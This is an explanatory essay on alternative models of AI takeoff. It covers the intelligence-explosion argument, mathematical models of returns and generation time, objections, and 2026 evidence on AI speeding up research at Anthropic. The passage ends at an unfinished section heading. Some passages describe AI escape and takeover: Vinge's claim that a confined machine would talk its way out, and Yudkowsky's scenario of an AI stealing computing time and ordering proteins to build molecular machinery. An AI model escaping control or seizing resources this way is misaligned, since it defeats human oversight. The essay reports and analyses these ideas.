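# Alternatives to the computational singularity model of AI takeoff

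## The singularity model and its four assumptions

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level usefulness to transforming the world. Writers describe a takeoff by its speed, its location and its order of events. In the best-known account, AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, until machine intelligence is far beyond human intelligence. This happens quickly and entirely inside computers. Medicine, industry, war and government change afterwards, because AI much smarter than people is then working on them.

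This account is the computational singularity model. Three writers did most to shape it: the statistician I. J. Good, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most rival accounts accept much of the model and reject a particular part, so comparing them requires knowing its parts.

### Good's argument

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He began by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.

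1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
3. Those machines could do the same. Good left this step implicit; *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells it out as a chain in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on.
4. There would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
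5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The doubtful move is from step 3 to step 4. A machine that can design a better machine can start a sequence of better machines, but the argument contains nothing about how long each one takes to design or how big each improvement is. If every successor is only slightly better than the last and takes longer to design, the sequence can continue indefinitely without an intelligence explosion.

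Good also assumed that the first ultraintelligent machine could feasibly be built. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody should bother to build a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that for double the money it could be ultraintelligent, though the factor of two is a guess. Another objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

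*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an earlier essay by Good, describes a route to the first machine. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, and by 1965 he considered it "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Both dates passed, but the argument doesn't depend on them. His technical guesses were more accurate, as he expected a very large artificial neural network, taught partly by reinforcement and fluent in ordinary language.

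### Vinge's singularity

Vinge first published on the singularity in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* on his web page. The version people usually cite is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Its subject is the technological creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. Vinge called that event a singularity because people's existing models of the world stop working at that point and "a new reality rules".

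Vinge's talk adds to Good's argument the claim that each step comes sooner than the one before, because a greater intelligence speeds up progress, including progress in making still greater intelligences. Vinge supported this with an analogy. Natural selection tests ideas by letting the world run, while people test them in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations even faster would make a comparable break with the human past. The analogy is suggestive, but it gives no rate for the later steps, and Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would follow.

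Vinge disagreed outright with Good about control. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought confinement would fail because a machine that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually give them "helpful advice" that let it escape. He also argued that laws against building such a machine would only ensure that someone else built it first, because each advance in automation brings an economic and military advantage.

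Vinge says in the talk that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is four years away. If it never comes, he expects hardware performance to level off because nobody can automate the design work that keeps it rising. No machine ever "wakes up", and people live through a golden age that is also an end of progress. Vinge's singularity therefore depends on superhuman intellect. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity", but Vinge judged that this still referred to normal progress.

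### Three schools

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered several different claims. In an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict when AI and other technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil |
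| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind | Predicting a smarter mind takes a mind as smart, so nobody can predict anything beyond that point | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can make better minds close a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows rapidly | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

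The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecast for 2099 might extend Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong event-horizon claim rules out any such forecast, while the strong explosion claim implies that progress would be much faster than forecast, because by then minds running at the speed of transistors would be doing the research.

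The computational singularity model belongs to the third school. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky also distinguished it from a general economic speed-up. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled an economy in which copies of scanned human brains do the skilled work, and found that it would double within months. But nothing in Hanson's model is smarter than an existing human.

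### Takeoff, transformative AI and recursive self-improvement

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the intelligence explosion, and the intelligence explosion as the process that leads to the singularity, a hypothesised end state. People can accept recursive self-improvement and still doubt that it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

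Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to design and build better AI, whether humans do most, some or none of the work. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), "self" means only that the process feeds back into itself. The process can involve more than a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a research arrangement of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, in which the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The same paper warns that more AI participation doesn't by itself show that such a process is being sustained, since a better component may not improve the system's general research ability.

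Researchers use the term "self-improvement" loosely. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found them applying it to models that revise their own answers, models that train on their own output, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. It also reports a scale from the AI company Anthropic that runs from humans writing all the code (before 2023), through coding assistants, coding agents, and agents that delegate work to other agents (the stage reached in 2026), to agents that design and train their successors. In the broad sense, then, recursive self-improvement is already under way. An intelligence explosion would also require this loop to make AI capability grow at a rapidly accelerating rate. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the field as divided on whether an explosion is possible,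 when it might come, and how dangerous it would be.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), defined transformative AI by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky meant the term to be more inclusive than "superintelligence". Many narrow systems could qualify if together they changed the world enough.

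Takeoff originally meant the time between artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as able as a person in every area, and superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, finds both endpoints hard to define and prefers to measure outcomes in the physical world. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. People outside the AI companies could see a takeoff measured this way.

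### Speed, continuity and concentration

Arguments about takeoff often conflate three questions: how fast it happens, whether it proceeds smoothly or in jumps, and whether one project or many end up with the capability.

The speed of a takeoff and its smoothness are separate properties. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* maps the debate as a set of connected modules, with separate ones for a self-improvement loop, a sudden jump in capability, and the growth of the world economy. Capability could jump without a self-improvement loop if early systems lacked one essential part, like a machine missing a gear, and became far more useful once somebody added it. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that the label "slow" confuses smoothness with timing, so "smooth" and "sharp" would be better terms. In a smooth takeoff, people put each generation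 of AI to work, and the results bring more resources to AI. A smooth takeoff may therefore finish sooner than a sharp one, in which AI does little for AI development until late.

A "slow" takeoff is slow only relative to a fast one. In the slow takeoff that Cotra describes, the world becomes unrecognisable within a few years of science being automated, whereas in the fast version this takes months.

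Concentration also varies separately. In one scenario from Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, which he attributes roughly to Hanson, AI enters the economy bit by bit, no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress, and growth rises continuously until the world economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. This takeoff is extremely fast, but smooth and spread out. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument that speed produces concentration, as part of what it calls the dominance doctrine. According to this argument, once AI does the AI research, progress depends only on how good your best AI is, so any lead keeps growing and rivals can never catch up. But this also requires that rivals can't copy, steal or buy enough of the leader's advances to keep pace, which a feedback loop doesn't ensure.

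### Returns, sufficiency, unity and order

None of these writers lists the model's premises in quite the following way. The division into four is meant for sorting the rival accounts, and someone else might divide the premises differently.

- Returns: each round of improvement makes the next fast enough for growth to keep accelerating.
- Sufficiency: research inside computers is enough, without waiting for factories or users.
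- Unity: what grows is one system, or one laboratory's systems.
- Order: machine intelligence changes first, and human abilities and institutions change afterwards.

The "intelligence explosion" scenario in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper contains all four assumptions. The first system to get sustained returns from improving itself gets them quickly, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on other people's computers, "without the need to build new chip factories first". By the time these gains run out, it is intelligent enough to work out how proteins fold. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, which is the main role human institutions play in the scenario. It uses the proteins to start building molecular machinery and much faster processors.

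Good and Vinge assumed less than the singularity model does. Good's machine improves by becoming larger and acquiring equipment, which somebody has to make. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might come from computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology, as well as from AI, so he did not commit to the Order assumption.

The Returns assumption fills the gap between steps 3 and 4 of Good's argument. It requires improvement to be fast enough, which high intelligence alone doesn't guarantee. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the threshold at the point where gains in research ability reproduce from one development cycle to the next faster than the remaining research gets harder. On this view, a machine could meet Good's definition of ultraintelligence without setting off an intelligence explosion, and a less capable machine in a better-connected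 research system could set one off. Returns is false in accounts where the feedback loop runs slowly or ends early.

Sufficiency can fail in production or in use. In Cotra's slow takeoff, the loop accelerates only after machines have taken over the physical work of making chips and everything else AI runs on. Amadori and colleagues report the reply that AI could relieve such shortages by speeding up the design and production of chips. That may well be right, but it gives up Sufficiency, because progress would still depend on factories. Sufficiency can also fail after a capability is developed, since it may stay in a laboratory for years while firms, hospitals and ministries work out what to do with it. Sufficiency fails in production on the account of takeoff as accelerating economic growth, and in use on the account of AI as a normal technology.

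Many AI agents can together satisfy Unity, as a thousand agents in one company's data centres would. Good expected machines to communicate so closely that it would be "a matter of definition" whether there were one or several, and he imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to join up. Yet *From AGI to ASI* counts division of labour among many agents as a separate mechanism of recursive improvement, and those agents need not have the same owner. The account of intelligence growing as a society of many minds contradicts Unity.

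Order is the assumption that most people make without noticing. In the 1962 essay, Good noticed it at least in passing, suggesting that if machines turned out to have a ceiling, specially bred human geniuses might break it. Five accounts deny Order. In two of them, humans improve before or alongside machines, either by becoming smarter as individuals or by improving their judgement and collective decisions. In a third, human knowledge and skill erode before any superintelligence arrives. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence without a sudden takeover, as economies, states and cultures come to depend on them less. In the social singularity, a term of Jedlička's, the mere expectation of a technological singularity breaks the ordinary dynamics of society.

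Someone can reject one of the assumptions and still hold the other three. For example, someone who thinks takeoff can't happen until factories are built can still expect growth to accelerate and one company to own the factories. Someone who expects institutions to decay before an intelligence explosion can still expect a full one, which the weakened institutions would then have to handle.

Alternatives to the model aren't necessarily slower. One of them, for example, is an economy that doubles every month. They aren't necessarily safer either. Amadori and colleagues' "extinction doctrine" covers both sudden hostile takeovers and paths on which people gradually cede control as AI replaces them in economic, political and social functions. Yudkowsky, who considered a very fast takeoff a real possibility, held that whether it was good or bad would depend on the AI's goals.

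## Whether AI that improves AI must explode

The Returns assumption, that growth keeps accelerating, depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, which speeds up the next improvement. But every improvement uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows the next one. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion express the balance between these effects as a single number.

### The exponent r

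Let A stand for the capability of the best AI systems. The standard model is

dA/dt = kA^r

The left-hand side is the speed at which capability rises, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly existing capability feeds back into further progress.

- If r is below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the last. Progress can continue forever, but it keeps slowing in percentage terms.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth.
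- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit in before a fixed date. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at that date. Mathematicians call this vertical asymptote a singularity.

Toby Ord of Oxford University reviews these models in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Modellers expect the equation to stop fitting before the date when capability would become infinite. It could still be a good model if it fitted while capability rose by many orders of magnitude.

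To get a value for r, modellers borrow a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. With λ = 0.8, for example, twice as many researchers get about 1.74 times as much done. The exponent β is above 0 and measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Because the exponent on A, 1 − β, is below 1, a fixed human workforce can't sustain even exponential growth.

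Now suppose AI does all the research. Let A be the efficiency with which AI systems use computing power, and C the amount of computing power. The number of AI researchers is then L = CA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = (δC^λ) A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, the part in brackets is the constant k, and r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when the research the extra AI workers add outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems.

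With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r is 1.3. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, r is 0.7. The table shows what happens in each case if the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.2 years | 6.5 years | 30 years | Doublings keep getting slower |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | Doublings keep the same pace |
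| 1.3 | 0.8 years | 0.15 years | 4.7 years | Vertical asymptote after 5.3 years |

AI improves AI in all three rows, but growth explodes only in the last. Near the borderline, small changes in λ or β can change the outcome greatly, and nobody can measure either precisely.

A measures efficiency here, so the model describes a growing number of equally able AI researchers, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". He treats the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter.

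### Generation time

The equation treats improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new AI model before it can contribute, so gains arrive in rounds. Ord's main result, from August 2026, is that vertical asymptotes become much harder to reach once a mathematical model includes these rounds.

If r = 2, k = 1, time is measured in years and A starts at 2, the continuous equation makes capability infinite after six months. If each round instead takes a year and adds the square of current capability, A is 6 after one year, 42 after two, 1,806 after three and more than three million after four. A eventually exceeds every exponential, because the factor by which it multiplies each year keeps rising (3, 7, 43, 1,807). But it never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds happen before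 any given date and each adds a finite amount.

A vertical asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds before some date, which is possible only if the rounds keep getting shorter. Generation time is the time that one pass around the loop takes, and Ord borrowed the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. His singularity theorem states that capability has a vertical asymptote if and only if it meets two conditions:

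- The Zeno condition: the generation times of all the rounds, however many there are, add up to a finite total.
- The boundlessness condition: the gains in capability from all the rounds add up without limit.

Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the first round takes one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite, so they fail the Zeno condition. There is no asymptote even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and even shrinking gains of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on are enough for an asymptote.

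In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI then takes over the research behind this. After the first doubling, the AI researchers work twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next. The one after that takes six months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... adds up to four years, at which point the computers would be infinitely fast.

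A minimum time per round removes the asymptote. Suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory can't produce a new chip any faster. The first four rounds go as before, and after 3.75 years the computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on, every doubling takes three months, so the computers are 32 times as fast after four years and 512 times as fast after five. Growth of sixteenfold a year is extremely fast, but it is still exponential.

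Ord thinks some floor is very likely. The feedback loops in AI range from decades (developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips) through months (finding a better way to train a model) to seconds (rewriting the software that surrounds a model). The loops that take seconds don't help much on their own, because an AI that keeps redesigning only its surrounding software will probably soon run out of improvements.

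In continuous models, growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, as in dA/dt = A log(A). Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Such growth falls in a narrow range, faster than growth at r = 1 but slower than growth at any higher r. If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, however, this kind of growth occurs by default whenever the proportional gain per round keeps rising.

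### Phases of an explosion

If each round improves A by a constant percentage and generation time has a floor, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases:

1. Humans do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation time falls. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher machine pace.
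4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The Returns assumption is true in the second phase and false from the third onwards. How much this matters depends on how far capability gets before the third phase, which the mathematics does not determine. The ceiling might be the limit of intelligence itself, but it could also be a much lower limit set by silicon chips, neural networks, or the available training data.

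The process could still be dangerous without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped growing, each year would still produce a decade's worth of progress. Ord points out that this would bring many of the same dangers as an explosion, even if the shape of the growth curve did not change.

He also suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their current generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. Capability scores alone are not enough to show whether growth is heading for a vertical asymptote. Suppose a laboratory's models improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the standard model, this would mean that r was above 1 and an asymptote was coming, but the same figures also fit a curve without one. Knowing whether training runs were getting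 shorter, and how much shorter they could get, would help distinguish the two. However, a laboratory has many loops of different lengths, and a regulator would have to decide which ones count.

### Objections to sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) rejects both the asymptote and the broader claim that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that AI may reach roughly human level but argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect such growth after that. Fast growth often fails to last. For example, a well-known 1960 model predicted that world population would reach infinity in 2026, but the United Nations projection Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

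He begins with the burden of proof, since extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. A claim like that surely needs a strong argument, but people who claim less bear a lighter burden. For example, a tenfold speed-up that then stays constant needs no sustained acceleration.

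Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

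Diminishing returns are real, but the standard model already includes them as β, and the question is whether β is larger than λ. The chip figures suggest that it is smaller. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times over that period, while the research effort behind it grew about eighteenfold. Each doubling therefore needed only about 14% more research effort than the one before. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, each doubling would have supplied 100% more. This means β was about a fifth of λ, and r was above 1. This rough calculation ignores the money and time needed to build factories, and software may behave differently from chips. Still, in one of Thorstad's main examples of diminishing returns, the returns would have been high enough for an explosion.

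Physical limits are the third obstacle. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much energy, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits guarantee that growth ends eventually, but they prevent an explosion only if they are near enough. Better software can also make AI more capable without smaller transistors.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power led only to linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

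For chess and Go, the result depends partly on the choice of scale. Strength in these games is usually given as an Elo rating, which Ord explains is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. If a program's Elo rises in a straight line, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. This argument doesn't obviously apply to weather forecasts. But the Returns assumption depends on the relationship between an AI's capability and the speed of AI research, and none of these five tasks measures that.

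The remaining objection concerns bottlenecks. If you speed up nine-tenths of a process and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. I think this is Thorstad's strongest objection, because it applies even if AI is brilliant at everything it does.

### Can research labour replace computing power?

The most obvious bottleneck is computing power. Researchers test their ideas by training models, so a million AI researchers might not achieve much without computers to run their experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more research labour can make up for a lack of computing power. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so better thinking can replace experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do.

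Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies if the supply of computing power is fixed. When σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ is greater than β. When σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if ideas get easier to find over time, which they find implausible because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

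They then estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over this period while researchers' wages rose. The idea is that if a laboratory responds by buying a lot more computing power per researcher, it probably finds the two easy to exchange. The data consisted of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the results depended completely on how the authors set up the model:

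- In the baseline version, which counts raw computing power, σ was 2.58. Labour and computing power are then strong substitutes, and an explosion is possible.
- The other version counts the number of experiments a laboratory could run at nearly the size of its largest models. These experiments get more expensive as the models grow. Here σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that extra labour is almost useless without extra experiments.

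Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of what the company spent on training. They acknowledge that this amounts to holding the number of large experiments constant, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the complements side of the line, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

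The study doesn't settle whether limited computing power would stop an explosion, but it shows that the answer depends on how large AI experiments need to be. AI can keep improving on existing hardware if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they need experiments on models close to the largest size, further progress will require more chips, and the speed of takeoff will depend on the growth of the wider economy.

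### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Eleven of them brought up computing power as a possible limit, and five data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas, and often expected the second to be harder to automate. Two of these fifteen thought the main difficulty was recognising which ideas are good, since AI can already generate plenty of ideas.

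Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, although sixteen interviews included some technical scepticism about explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched one sceptical argument after another fail. The more sceptical participants said that companies that depend on investors have reasons to exaggerate.

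I put limited weight on these numbers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion to participants as a process "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities", and exponential growth requires only r = 1. A participant could therefore expect an explosion by this definition and still reject the Returns assumption.

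### Evidence from inside Anthropic

There is now direct evidence for the period just after those interviews. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

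The main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many test results into one score. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR's best estimate of the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, as possible explanations for this gap.

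The index measures only how capable the models are, so a faster rise doesn't show that AI caused it. METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

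Other ways of measuring the effect also have problems. One is to ask staff how much faster AI makes them. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic in May for relying on such a survey, because the sample was small and people are bad at judging their own speed-up. Another is to count how much code a company produces, but more code doesn't mean equally more progress. In an example from a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, a team that can produce code more easily can test more product ideas and still find good ones only about as often as before.

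Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it defines as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of that document. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in its investigation.

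### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply after METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave this less than a 4% chance.

All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

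The forecasters used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend. Extrapolating the speed-up reported by staff gives a date of mid-2028, and extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Their more detailed model, restricted to scenarios with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on data from a single company. METR's report was also the biggest influence on the forecasts, which further weakens that evidence.

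The group's forecasts have moved a lot within one year. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully replaces human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. The large change came in November. It is reasonable to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but one that moves this much in three months could easily move again. Others also responded to METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, but also notes that there are many sceptics.

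### One speed-up is compatible with either answer

Even if METR's estimate is exactly right, it doesn't show that r is above 1. Suppose λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, so that r = 0.7 and there is no explosion. If AI quadruples a company's research labour, progress still becomes twice as fast straight away, because 4^0.5 = 2. Progress then slows in percentage terms as the problems get harder. In the case with r = 1.3, the same initial doubling would be the start of an explosion.

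Thorstad makes a similar point against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent machines. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater ability as a designer led to the computer, when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from early computing, when many easy discoveries remained, can't show that the same proportion holds over many rounds of design. Ord reaches the same conclusion mathematically. Returns over a limited period are only partial evidence for or against a vertical asymptote, because whether growth has one depends on the whole future curve.

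The evidence from Anthropic makes r below 1 somewhat less likely than it seemed when Thorstad was writing. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that it observed no strong diminishing returns. But a company may not be able to see a bottleneck until it reaches one.

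A better test would be whether the pace rises again in 2027, as AI takes over more of the research, and by more than growth in computing power can explain. If it does, generation times would help show how much further the acceleration could go. The test scores may become less useful because the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

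## Takeoff as accelerating economic growth

In some accounts, takeoff is faster growth of the whole economy. AI research still speeds up, but so does the production of electricity, machines, chips and robots, and each helps to produce the others. Sufficiency does not hold in these accounts, because progress has to wait for factories to be built. Unity does not hold in most of them either, since thousands of firms own the factories. The Returns assumption can still hold.

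### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, looked for precedents in estimates of world output over the past two million years. For most of that time, the estimates are based on population, because people lived near subsistence and more output mostly meant more people. He found that a few long periods of exponential growth, which he called modes, fit the whole history well.

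| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

If the next speed-up is as large as one of these three (a factor of 150, 250 or 145), the economy's doubling time would fall from about 330 weeks under industry to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Even at the slower end, the economy would grow more than six-million-fold in a year, so it would soon run into physical limits. Hanson expected a transition of this kind within a century.

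He also suggested why growth might jump. Some process inside an economy is usually growing much faster than the rest, but it slows once it depends on the rest for customers and materials. Very occasionally the fast process reorganises the whole economy, which then grows at the new rate. A process like this may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology.

Three speed-ups are a tiny sample, and one of them compares human output with the size of animal brains. The result also depends on the choice of model. Hanson fitted a simpler model that matched the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%) and gave a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

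The preferred model has also predicted growth poorly since he published it. In the model, farming and industry contribute equally in 2020, which implies world growth of about 5.5% a year by then. Actual growth in the 2010s was about 3% a year.

There may not be separate modes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that continuous acceleration could also explain why growth since the Industrial Revolution has been so much faster, though the simplest curve of that kind fits worse and reaches infinity in 2004. Hanson wrote in the abstract of a later version of his paper that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time measured in days. "Weakly" seems about right, because the history is good evidence that growth rates can change enormously but poor evidence about the size or date of the next change.

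### Christiano's slow takeoff

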